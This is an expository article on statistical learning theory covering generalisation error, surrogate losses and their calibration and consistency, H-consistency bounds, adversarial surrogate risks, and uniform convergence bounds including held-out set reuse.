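# Generalisation error and the training criterion: when minimising a surrogate loss gives good out-of-sample performance

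## What training minimises and what it is meant to achieve

A machine learning program develops a rule for making predictions by adjusting it until it does well on a set of examples. A spam filter starts from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a language model starts from text in which the next word is already known. The program adjusts the rule to lower the training criterion, which is usually an average penalty, or loss, for bad predictions on the examples. A low training criterion has little value in itself, since the filter's owner already knows which of the old emails were spam. The owner wants the filter to be accurate on emails that have not arrived yet. The usual measure of this is the generalisation error, or risk, which is the expected loss of the finished model on a new example from the same source as the training data.

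The training criterion and the generalisation error often fall together, but it is easy to construct cases in which they do not. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how they are related, and it owes much to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published around 1970.

### The basic quantities

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the definitions with the example of a visitor to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. Each papaya is a pair (x, y), where x holds the two measurements and y is 1 if the fruit is tasty and 0 otherwise. The data distribution D determines how likely each pair is to turn up in the market. The learner doesn't know D and has only a sample S of n papayas, already tasted, which the theory normally assumes are drawn independently from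 D.

A predictor, or hypothesis, is a function h that turns x into a guess about y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad the guess is. The loss that measures what the learner really cares about is the target loss; for papayas it is naturally 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two averages follow:

R(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from D

R_S(h) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(h(x_i), y_i) over the n sample pairs

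The first is the risk and the second is the empirical risk, or training error. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(h) is the probability of a mistake on the next papaya and R_S(h) is the fraction of mistakes among those already tasted. The difference R(h) − R_S(h) is the generalisation gap. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions for neural networks, where h depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

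Even a perfect learner may not reach zero risk, because two papayas with the same colour and softness can taste different. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any function could reach, and a model's excess risk is its risk minus the Bayes risk.

A learner usually searches only a hypothesis class, a set of functions that someone fixes before looking at the data. The class might be all rectangles in the plane of colour and softness, or all the functions that a certain neural network can compute. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the member of the class with the lowest training error.

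### A perfect fit that predicts at chance

Suppose that the visitor's instruments are so fine that no two papayas give the same measurements. A predictor could then store every papaya in the sample with its taste, and toss a coin for any other papaya. Its training error is 0, so empirical risk minimisation over all functions could select it, but its risk is 1/2. If measurements do repeat, and the stored ones account for a share q of the fruit in the market, the risk is (1 − q)/2, which falls only as the table covers more of the market. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a version that answers "not tasty" for every fruit outside the table, on an island where half the fruit is tasty, and get the same risk of 1/2. They also show that a polynomial with a threshold can reproduce this behaviour exactly, so an ordinary-looking formula may behave as a memorising table.

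No learning rule works for all distributions. The "no free lunch" theorem in the same textbook shows that for any learner whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no errors, yet the learner has a chance of at least 1/7 of ending with a risk of 1/8 or more. The proof takes 2n inputs and considers every way of labelling them. A sample of n reveals at most half of the labels, and for each input outside the sample, the learner's guess is right under exactly half of the labellings. Averaged over the labellings, the risk is therefore at least 1/4. A learner succeeds because it favours some functions over others in advance, whether through the choice of class or through a prior, a weighting of hypotheses fixed before the data are seen.

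The training error is misleading for the table because the table's entries come from the same papayas that are used to score it. For a predictor fixed before the sample is drawn, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the risk, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the risk. The practical remedy is to hold some examples back. The training set is used to fit the parameters, the validation set to choose among fitted models (for instance, when deciding how long to train), and the test set, ideally only once, to estimate the risk of the final choice. If the chosen model's true error rate is 10%, its measured rate on 10,000 independent test examples will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000.

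That figure holds only if the test set has not influenced the model. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, introducing *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", splitting the data into training and test sets. It also reports critics' complaint that researchers who compete on the same test set for long enough begin to fit their models to it.

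### Why training does not minimise the target loss

Because D is unknown, the learner cannot compute R(h) or minimise it directly, so it uses a sample in place of the population. Most training algorithms also minimise a surrogate loss instead of the number of errors on the sample, even though the learner can count those errors.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. In *Training a Classifier*, Grosse objects to using the error count here because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in the parameters nearly always leaves every example on the same side of the decision boundary, so the count stays the same and the algorithm has no direction to follow. At the rare settings where an example crosses the boundary, the count jumps by one and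 its gradient is undefined.

Minimising the number of errors directly is hard in general, even without relying on gradients and even for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, studied examples made of yes/no attributes. Suppose a simple rule of the kind "this attribute is present and that one is absent" is right on a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, for any fixed ε above zero. Finding a linear classifier that is right on 1/2 + ε of them is then NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for doing it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that few computer scientists expect to have any. For example, even when such a rule fits 99% of the data, finding a linear classifier that fits 51% is intractable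 in the worst case, although giving every example the more common label achieves at least 50%. Real data need not be the worst case. Fast algorithms exist when some linear classifier fits every example, and also when the only exceptions are labels that are wrong at random.

The standard solution is to replace the target loss with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise. For a linear classifier with score s and a label y written as +1 or −1, a prediction is wrong when ys is negative, and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys). The hinge loss is never less than the 0-or-1 loss, and it is convex in the weights, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Models that output probabilities mostly use the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The average log loss is also called cross-entropy. Zhong (2025),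 in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives the same two reasons for replacing the target loss, intractability and lack of smoothness, and asks what minimising the surrogate guarantees about the target. The basic requirement is consistency, which means that if the surrogate's excess risk goes to zero, so does the target's.

### Lower log loss with more errors

Consistency is a property of the limit. Before the limit is reached, two models can rank in opposite orders under the surrogate and the target, as an example with ten cases shows. Each case belongs to one of two classes, and a model makes an error when it gives the true class a probability below 1/2.

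| | Probability given to the true class | Mean log loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 on nine cases, 0.4 on one | 0.551 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.95 on eight cases, 0.45 on two | 0.201 | 2 |

The total log loss is 9 × 0.511 + 0.916 = 5.51 for A and 8 × 0.051 + 2 × 0.799 = 2.01 for B. Training on log loss would therefore select B, although B makes twice as many mistakes. Nearly all of B's advantage comes from cases that both models get right. Raising the probability of the true class from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.46 per case without correcting any mistakes, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 on one of B's mistakes would correct that mistake but lower the loss by only 0.20.

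The log loss does limit the number of errors. With two classes, each mistake adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total, so a model with a total of 2.01 can make at most two mistakes. Model A's total of 5.51 would have allowed seven. A low surrogate loss therefore limits how high the target loss can be, but within that limit, a model with a slightly lower surrogate loss than another may make more or fewer errors.

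A change in confidence can also change the log loss without changing any of the predicted classes. Multiplying model A's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities) by 5 changes the 0.6 to 0.88 and the 0.4 to 0.12, and the mean log loss drops to 0.326. Multiplying the original log-odds by 20 instead raises the mean to 0.811, because the loss on the single mistake is then 8.1. The model makes one error in all three cases.

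*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real training runs, in which pretrained models were fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. Over 15 runs, the mean log loss on validation data was lowest, at 0.900, after about eight passes through the training data, and had climbed to 2.555 by the 25th. Over the same period, mean validation accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.3%, and in 12 of the 15 runs it did not fall. Stopping each run at its lowest validation loss would therefore have lost more than five points of accuracy on average. *Don't stop me now* (2026) treats this as a general hazard in choosing which stage of a training run to keep, and cites earlier work that traced such rises in loss to a small group of examples with extremely large losses. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports language models that kept improving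 on other tasks after their validation loss had started to rise. Log loss is still useful when someone is going to act on the model's stated probabilities, because confident errors then do real damage and the error count does not distinguish them from other errors.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Using a surrogate loss is one of several reasons a trained model can perform worse than the best possible predictor. The table below separates their effects, all measured by the target loss. The numbers are invented, with the best possible error rate set at 4% both on the training distribution and in use.

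| Predictor | Error rate | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all functions | 4% | |
| Best in the class, by target loss | 6% | approximation, +2 |
| Best in the class, by expected surrogate loss | 7% | surrogate, +1 |
| Exact minimiser of the training criterion | 11% | estimation, +4 |
| Model that training returns | 10% | optimisation, −1 |
| The same model in use | 15% | change of data or goal, +5 |

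Approximation error comes from using a limited class of functions. If tasty papayas form a circle in the plane of colour and softness, for example, no rectangle will match it. Surrogate error arises when the function with the lowest expected log loss or hinge loss in the class is not the one with the fewest errors. Estimation error comes from training on a sample instead of the whole population. The memorising table's class contains every function, so it has no approximation error, and its problem is entirely estimation error.

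The optimisation part is the effect of stopping short of the exact minimum. It can be negative, as in the table, because the exact minimiser also fits chance features of the sample, and a model from slightly earlier in the run may have lower risk. The last part appears when the model is used on data that differ from the training data, or when the users' purpose differs from the target loss the designers wrote down. If the best achievable error also differs between the two settings, the right measure of this part is the change in excess risk.

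The three-way split into approximation, estimation and optimisation error comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007), which analyses how to learn best with limited data and computing time. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take time to process, and minimising less precisely saves time. Thorough minimisation therefore makes sense when data are the main limit, but when computing time is, it can be better to minimise less precisely and process more examples. The analysis covers models that are linear in their parameters, with convex losses. Ordinary gradient descent reads all n examples at every step, while stochastic gradient descent reads one chosen at random, and the number of steps it needs for a given accuracy does not depend on n to leading order. Stochastic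 gradient descent was worse at minimising the training loss but gave a lower expected risk for the same computing time.

The names of the parts vary between authors. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the surrogate part "optimization error", and their approximation error includes the Bayes risk.

Proofs rarely control all three parts together. Jiao and colleagues observe that analyses built around a function class often assume exact minimisation, which sets the optimisation part to zero. These analyses then bound the estimation part by the largest gap between training error and risk across the class. Some guarantees also cover the training algorithm, but those that Jiao and colleagues present in full are for networks built from many small subnetworks in parallel. Even a complete account of the three parts deals with one loss and one distribution, so it does not cover the effect of using a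 surrogate loss or of a change in distribution when the model is used. A larger test set from the same source as the training data does not help with a change in distribution either. It would measure the 10% in the table more precisely, but users would still meet 15%.

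## When a smooth loss can stand in for the error rate

If a learner has unlimited data and can use any function, what training minimises can differ from what its users want only because a surrogate loss has replaced the error rate. In this ideal case, with two classes and most common losses, a model that reaches the lowest possible expected surrogate loss also reaches the lowest possible error rate. The guarantee is weaker for models that fall slightly short of the minimum, and it can fail for learners restricted to some class of functions. With more than two classes, or with inputs that an attacker can alter, some popular losses lack this guarantee even in the ideal case.

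### The best score at a single input

A two-class model assigns each input x a real-valued score f(x) and predicts the positive class when the score is positive. The label y is +1 or −1, and the margin m = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. A margin loss φ(m) depends only on the margin.

A learner that can use any function can choose the score at each input separately, so it is enough to study one input. Let η be the probability that an example with this input is positive. The expected loss of a score s there is

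C(s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

and the prediction with the fewest errors is positive when η is above 1/2. For the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), the derivative of C is zero when e^s = η/(1 − η), so the best score is the log-odds of the positive class. This is the log loss of a model that turns its score into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For the hinge loss, C(s) equals 1 − (2η − 1)s between −1 and 1 and rises outside that interval on both sides, so the best score is at one of the two ends.

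| Loss | φ(m) | Best score | Best score at η = 0.7 | Least extra loss for a wrong sign at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | +1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.42 | 0.083 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.85 | 0.082 |

All four best scores have the right sign. The squared, exponential and logistic scores also determine η, while the hinge score is the same for an η of 0.51 as for 0.99. The last column is φ(0) minus the lowest value of C, because among scores with the wrong sign, C is lowest at zero or just beyond it.

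### From surrogate risk to error rate

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, turned this single-input comparison into a theorem about whole models. They define H(η) as the lowest value of C(s) over all scores, and H⁻(η) as the lowest over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η other than 1/2, so that a score with the wrong sign always gives a C(s) above H(η).

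To measure the cost, let t = |2η − 1|, the difference between the probabilities of the two classes. The psi-transform ψ(t) is H⁻ − H at η = (1 + t)/2 or, if that is not a convex function of t, the largest convex function lying below it. For every non-negative margin loss, every function f and every distribution,

ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*

where R\* is the Bayes risk, R_φ(f) is the expected surrogate loss and R_φ\* is its lowest possible value.

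The proof starts with the inputs where f predicts the less likely class. At each of them, f errs with the larger of the probabilities η and 1 − η instead of the smaller, which adds |2η − 1| to its probability of error. The excess error R(f) − R\* is therefore the average over all inputs of a quantity that equals |2η − 1| where f has the wrong sign and zero elsewhere. Since ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality bounds ψ(R(f) − R\*) by the average of ψ applied to this quantity. Inputs with the right sign add nothing to that average, because ψ(0) = 0, and the extra surrogate loss of f there is at least zero. At an input with the wrong sign, ψ(|2η − 1|) is at most H⁻(η) − H(η), the least extra surrogate loss that any wrong-sign score can have, so it is at most the extra surrogate loss of f. Averaging over inputs then shows that ψ(R(f) − R\*) is at most the average extra surrogate loss of f, which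 is the right-hand side.

No better bound of this form exists. For any t, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a function with an excess error of exactly t and an excess surrogate risk as close to ψ(t) as desired. They also prove that a margin loss is consistent if and only if it is classification-calibrated.

A convex loss φ can stand in for the error rate exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. The slope of C at s = 0 is then (2η − 1)φ′(0). When η is above 1/2, this slope is negative, so a small positive score gives a lower loss than zero, and convexity ensures that no negative score does. This argument fails if φ has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0, which is strictly convex and always decreasing. At an input with η = 0.6, raising the score from zero lowers the loss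 on positive examples at a rate of 0.6 × 1 but raises it on negative examples at a rate of 0.4 × 2, so zero is the best score. Negative scores approaching zero, such as −0.01 and −0.001, bring the loss as close as desired to its minimum, yet their error rate stays at 60% instead of 40%. The same happens for every η between 1/3 and 2/3.

The kink in the hinge loss is at a margin of 1, where it does not affect calibration. A loss can also be consistent without being convex. The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(m) is calibrated and has ψ(t) = t, but because it is not convex, descent algorithms can get stuck in poor local minima.

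### How much error a small surrogate excess allows

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so the shape of ψ near zero matters more in practice than consistency does.

| Loss | ψ(t) | Largest excess error when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01 | Excess surrogate risk that guarantees an excess error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | t | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared | t² | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
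| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| Logistic | ½[(1 + t) ln(1 + t) + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)] | 0.14 | 0.00005 |

Comparing the losses at a single value is a little arbitrary, since doubling a loss doubles its excess risk without changing the model. Rescaling a loss does not change the shape of its bound, however. Halving the excess hinge risk halves the guaranteed excess error, while the other three excess risks have to fall to about a quarter to achieve the same reduction.

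Curvature at zero explains the difference. For a small score, C(s) is roughly φ(0) + (2η − 1)φ′(0)s + ½φ″(0)s², and its minimum is about (2η − 1)²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) below φ(0). At an input where the class probabilities differ by 0.01, a wrong prediction adds 0.01 to the error rate but only about 0.00005 to the exponential loss. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, and the same mistake adds 0.01 to it.

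The slow rate comes from inputs whose label is close to a coin toss, so the rate is faster on distributions with few such inputs. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, states that if η is always at least a away from 1/2, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0) − H(1/2 − a). With the exponential loss and an η that is always at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, the divisor is 0.083. An excess surrogate risk of 0.001 then limits the excess error to 0.012, compared with 0.045 under the general bound. Bartlett and colleagues also prove intermediate rates for distributions where near-ties are possible but rare.

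Gradient methods converge faster on smooth losses, but smoothing the hinge loss weakens the bound on excess error. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, examined this trade-off with the smoothed hinge loss (1/γ) ln(1 + e^(γ(1 − m))), which approaches the ordinary hinge as γ grows. They show that ψ(t) is at least t − (1/γ) ln(1/t), which approaches the hinge's value, t, as γ increases. Computing ψ directly shows that when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, the excess error can be at most about 0.09 for γ = 1 and 0.018 for γ = 10, compared with 0.01 for the hinge.

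A smooth loss can avoid the square-root rate if its curved parts lie away from zero. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) join a straight segment on the margins from −1 to 1 to smooth tails on either side. With exponential tails, the loss is 2 − m in the middle, e^(1 − m) above 1 and 2 + e^(−1 − m) below −1. The values and slopes match at both joins, so the loss is convex and differentiable everywhere. When the positive class leads by t, C(1) is t below φ(0), so ψ(t) is at least t, the same rate as for the hinge. An earlier theorem gives smooth losses a square-root rate, but it does not apply here because it assumes positive curvature at zero. If the straight segment runs from −τ to τ, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by τ, so the guarantee becomes useless as τ shrinks to zero.

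Mohri and Zhong credit Cao and colleagues (2025) with an earlier family of smooth losses that also has linear rates. By their account, the earlier family's explicit two-class form is a special case of the linear-core family, and its multiclass versions require solving an auxiliary optimisation problem at each gradient step.

In one experiment on linear-core losses, Mohri and Zhong compute the excess error and the excess surrogate risk exactly for a biased coin whose probability of heads exceeds 1/2 by between 0.0001 and 0.1. The excess error is proportional to the excess linear-core risk, but to the square root of the excess logistic risk. This checks the formulas without training a model. In another experiment, they train an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting labels mainly on ambiguous images. With 30% of labels corrupted,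 test accuracy was 80.5% for a linear-core loss and 77.8% for log loss, and the linear-core loss led by 1.0 to 2.7 points at every noise level from 20% to 60%. Mohri and Zhong attribute the lead to the loss's constant gradient on low-margin examples, which keeps the model from adjusting to each wrong label. The ordinary hinge loss also has this property but was not included in the comparison, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the smooth tail.

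They also report a large speed-up in labelling the words of a sentence by part of speech. On a standard dataset whose tag set they artificially enlarged to 4,000 tags, a linear-core model reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds, while a conditional random field, a standard model for sequences, took 78.4 seconds. The speed-up comes from sampling pairs of labels at each step instead of summing over all of them, and is not directly related to the rate of ψ.

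### When the learner can use only some functions

In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, each excess risk is the difference between a function's risk and the lowest risk that any function can achieve. When training is restricted to a smaller class of functions, the surrogate error described earlier can be large even with unlimited data.

Suppose the class consists of functions f(x) = wx with a single adjustable weight w, and that 80% of examples have x = 1 and are positive, while 20% have x = 10 and are negative. Any positive w misclassifies 20% of examples, and any negative w misclassifies 80%. At w = 0, the slope of the expected surrogate loss is φ′(0) × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10), or −1.2φ′(0). Each example at x = 10 contributes ten times as much to this slope as one at x = 1, although both count equally in the error rate. Since φ′(0) is negative, the slope is positive, and a convex expected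 loss must have its minimum at a negative w. All four losses in the tables therefore select a classifier with four times as many errors as the best in the class.

An H-consistency bound, where H is the hypothesis class, compares a model with the best function in its own class. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) gives the general form, which includes a correction called the minimisability gap. For a given loss, the gap is the lowest expected loss of any single function in the class, minus the average over inputs of the lowest expected loss that any function in the class has at that input. It is zero when one function can be the best at every input. In the example above, the lowest expected hinge loss is 0.88, at w = −0.1, but for each input, some function in the class has zero loss there. The gap is therefore 0.88 for the hinge loss and 0.2 for the error rate.

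Call a class complete if its functions can take every real value at each input. For a complete class and the hinge loss, the bound is

R(h) − R(H) + M(H) ≤ R_φ(h) − R_φ(H) + M_φ(H)

where R(H) and R_φ(H) are the lowest error rate and hinge risk in the class, and M(H) and M_φ(H) are the corresponding gaps. It follows from the single-input inequality in the earlier proof. At each input, the extra error is at most the extra hinge loss, and the two sides of the bound are the averages of these quantities. For the hinge minimiser in the example, the left side is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.88. Its error can therefore exceed the best in the class by at most 0.68, and the true difference is 0.6. As Mao and colleagues point out, training cannot reduce the part of the bound that comes from the gaps.

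Mohri and Zhong prove the same bound for linear-core losses, again for complete classes, and describe such bounds as strictly stronger than consistency over all functions. For a complete class, however, each gap equals the approximation error under its loss, so the inequality reduces to the earlier one, which measures both risks against the best of all functions. The new concept helps when the class limits the size of the scores. For example, the class of all functions with scores between −½ and ½ can have a large approximation error under log loss, because no score in that range corresponds to near-certainty. Its gap is still zero, because one function can take the best allowed score at every input. Zhong derives bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer.

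When the class of classifiers is restricted, label noise can make minimising a convex surrogate loss fail. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, considered a broad family of differentiable convex losses that includes the exponential and logistic losses. For each loss and each rate of random label flips between 0 and 1/2, they constructed a dataset that some linear classifier fits perfectly when the labels are clean. Minimising the loss on the noisy labels gives a classifier that is right on only half of the examples.

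A dataset of four positive examples illustrates this: one at (1, 0), one at (0.01, 0.05) and two at (0.01, −0.01). The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly. If 10% of labels are flipped, the logistic loss is lowest at weights of about 2.3 and 18.8, which misclassify both examples at (0.01, −0.01). With clean labels, increasing the first weight would keep lowering the loss and eventually classify all four examples correctly. With flipped labels, a large first weight produces a large loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0), which keeps that weight at about 2.3. The second weight affects only the other three examples, and (0.01, 0.05) pulls it up more strongly than the two at (0.01, −0.01) pull it down. An unrestricted learner would classify all four examples correctly, since η is 0.9 at every input.

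### Several classes and rankings

With more than two classes, a model usually gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The multiclass hinge loss of Crammer and Singer is max(0, 1 + the highest score of any wrong class − the score of the true class). When no class has a probability above 1/2, the expected loss is lowest when all the scores are equal, so minimising it does not favour the most probable class. Suppose that three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Equal scores give an expected loss of 1. If the first class leads the others by a small amount d, the expected loss rises to 0.4(1 − d) + 0.6(1 + d) = 1 + 0.2d. A sequence of models in which the second class leads by less and less also approaches the minimum, but its error rate is 70%, compared with 60% for predicting the first class.

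Minimising an inconsistent surrogate may still limit the error. In *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) use the calibration function, which is the smallest excess surrogate risk compatible with an excess target risk of at least ε. If this function is positive for every ε above some level, driving the excess surrogate risk to zero brings the excess target risk to at most that level. The surrogate is consistent if that level is zero.

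For the Crammer–Singer loss, a short calculation gives a level of 1/2. The excess error at an input can exceed 1/2 only if some class has probability p > 1/2 there, and failing to predict that class gives an excess surrogate loss of at least 2p − 1. If the excess surrogate risk is δ, the excess error is therefore at most (1 + δ)/2. This guarantee is weak, but the loss is fully consistent on any distribution where each input has a majority class.

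Accepting an inconsistent surrogate can also save computation. When the number of possible outputs is huge, as in labelling a whole sequence, a consistent surrogate may need too many optimisation steps to be practical. Struminsky and colleagues found that, for a tree-structured target loss, a surrogate with a worse limiting error may approach that limit faster.

The Crammer–Singer loss can even be the better choice. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, constructed a sequence of data sources that linear scores can classify perfectly. The error of a learner using the Crammer–Singer loss went to zero, but with a multiclass relative of the logistic loss, the error stayed bounded away from zero, even though that loss is consistent over all functions. The difference arises because the Crammer–Singer loss is consistent within the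 class when some function in the class makes no errors. Zhong cites the result as a reason to study consistency for the class a learner uses.

A loss that is consistent for classification can also be inconsistent for a different target. Suppose the aim is to rank positive examples above negative ones, with a tie counting as half a mistake. Take two inputs with η of 0.9 and 0.6. The best hinge score is +1 for both, so the model ties them and makes half a mistake on every pair with different labels. Ranking the first input higher would be wrong on only 14% of these pairs. The best logistic and exponential scores rise with η, so they give the right order. Mao and colleagues prove bounds that carry over from the exponential and logistic classification losses to the corresponding ranking losses, and show that the hinge loss has no such bound.

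### Inputs that an attacker can alter

In adversarial classification, an attacker can move each input by up to a distance r before the model sees it, and the model errs if its score has the wrong sign anywhere within reach. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example with the largest surrogate loss within reach. No convex loss φ is consistent for the adversarial error rate on all distributions. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapt a short counterexample from earlier work. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point in it to any other. A constant prediction has an error rate of 1/2, the best possible. A function that scores 1/n at the centre and −1/n elsewhere has an error rate of 1 for every n, because the attacker can always find a point with the wrong sign.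 But its adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows, and φ(0) is the lowest value that a convex loss allows on this distribution.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss avoids this failure on every distribution exactly when the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is below φ(0) for some s. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function at two points is never below its value at the midpoint. When the condition holds, the best scores stay away from zero even if the classes are equally likely, so a tiny change in those scores cannot flip the prediction. The ρ-margin loss satisfies the condition. It falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of ρ and is flat on both sides. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) shows that convex losses also fail calibration for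 several common restricted classes, including networks with one hidden layer. The paper's simulations include losses that pass the single-input calibration test but are still inconsistent, because the adversarial loss at an input depends on the scores around it.

The counterexample is an unusual distribution, and Frank gets positive results by restricting the data instead of the loss. If some classifier has no adversarial errors, the excess adversarial error is at most the excess adversarial surrogate risk divided by φ(0). If some adversarial errors are unavoidable, the bound depends on the distribution of the data after an optimal attack. Let η\* be the probability of the positive class under that distribution. If |η\* − 1/2| ≥ a always holds, the earlier low-noise bound applies with an extra factor of (3 + √5)/2 (about 2.6).

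In one of Frank's examples, η is 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on another, and the attacker cannot push points past the middle of the gap between them. An optimal attack then leaves the data unchanged, and a is 1/4. If the excess adversarial risk is 0.01, the excess adversarial error is at most 0.052 for the hinge loss and 0.20 for the exponential loss. The corresponding limits without an attacker are 0.02 and 0.075.

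A third bound covers convex losses when η\* comes close to 1/2 but equals it with probability zero. Frank applies it to two overlapping normal distributions with equal variance. The optimal attack moves each distribution towards the other by r. The bound weakens as r approaches half the distance between the means, and fails when r reaches it because the two distributions then coincide.

These conditions are hard to check on real data because they concern an optimal attack that nobody knows in advance. An attack can create near-ties, so low noise in the original data is not enough. Frank leaves open which properties of the original data would rule out such near-ties, and whether the bounds are the best possible.

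## Guarantees that cover every model in a class

Even with a consistent surrogate loss, training on a finite sample tends to choose a model whose error on that sample is low partly by luck. The classical remedy is a uniform convergence bound, which limits the gap between training error and risk for every model in the class at once, and so holds for whichever model training returns. Such bounds work well for choosing from a list of candidates, but for large neural networks they are usually too large to be informative.

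### A finite list of models

Suppose that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. For a single model h, fixed before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|R_S(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Now take a finite class H with |H| models. The probability that at least one of them is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 2|H|e^(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

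|R_S(h) − R(h)| ≤ √[(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Zhao (2026) gives the proof in this form in *From Approximation to Emergence*. It holds however similar the models are, because the union bound does not require the events to be independent. The loss must be bounded, though. If it ranges over an interval of length Δ, the right-hand side is Δ times larger. The log loss has no upper limit, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

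For example, a team might save 1,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different stages of training, and measure the error rate of each on the same 10,000 held-out examples. With δ = 0.05, the bound is √[(7.60 + 3.00)/20,000], or 0.023. The team can be 95% confident that all 1,000 measured error rates are within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones, so the true error rate of the checkpoint that measured best is at most 4.6 points above the lowest true error rate among them. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, from 1.4 points for one model to 3.0 for a million, because the bound depends on that number only through its logarithm.

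The guarantee is much stronger for a checkpoint that makes no mistakes on the held-out set. A model with risk ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The union bound then limits the risk to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.1% here.

### Reusing the held-out set

These figures assume that all 1,000 checkpoints existed before anyone looked at the held-out results. But developers often look at the scores, change the model and test again.

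In an extreme case, a developer submits 1,000 classifiers for a two-class problem, each of which labels inputs by tossing a coin, and sees how each scores on the held-out examples. The developer then reverses the predictions of every classifier that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. After the reversals, each classifier is right on about 50.4% of the held-out examples, and the vote is right on about 60% of them, but the vote is still right on only half of new examples.

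The 2.3-point bound holds for all the original classifiers, but it doesn't cover the vote, which was not one of them. Depending on the scores, the developer could have ended up with any of 2^1,000 votes, one for each pattern of reversals. Replacing |H| with that number gives a bound of 19 points, which covers the 10-point error. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) credits this kind of attack to Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. After k rounds of feedback, the attack can inflate the score by an amount of order √(k/n), whereas the error for k models fixed in advance is of order √(ln k / n).

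In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to limit overfitting to a reused held-out set. Their procedure compares a model's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it shows the developer only the training score. Otherwise, it shows the held-out score with random noise added. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), such methods allow quadratically more queries in the worst case than an ordinary held-out set.

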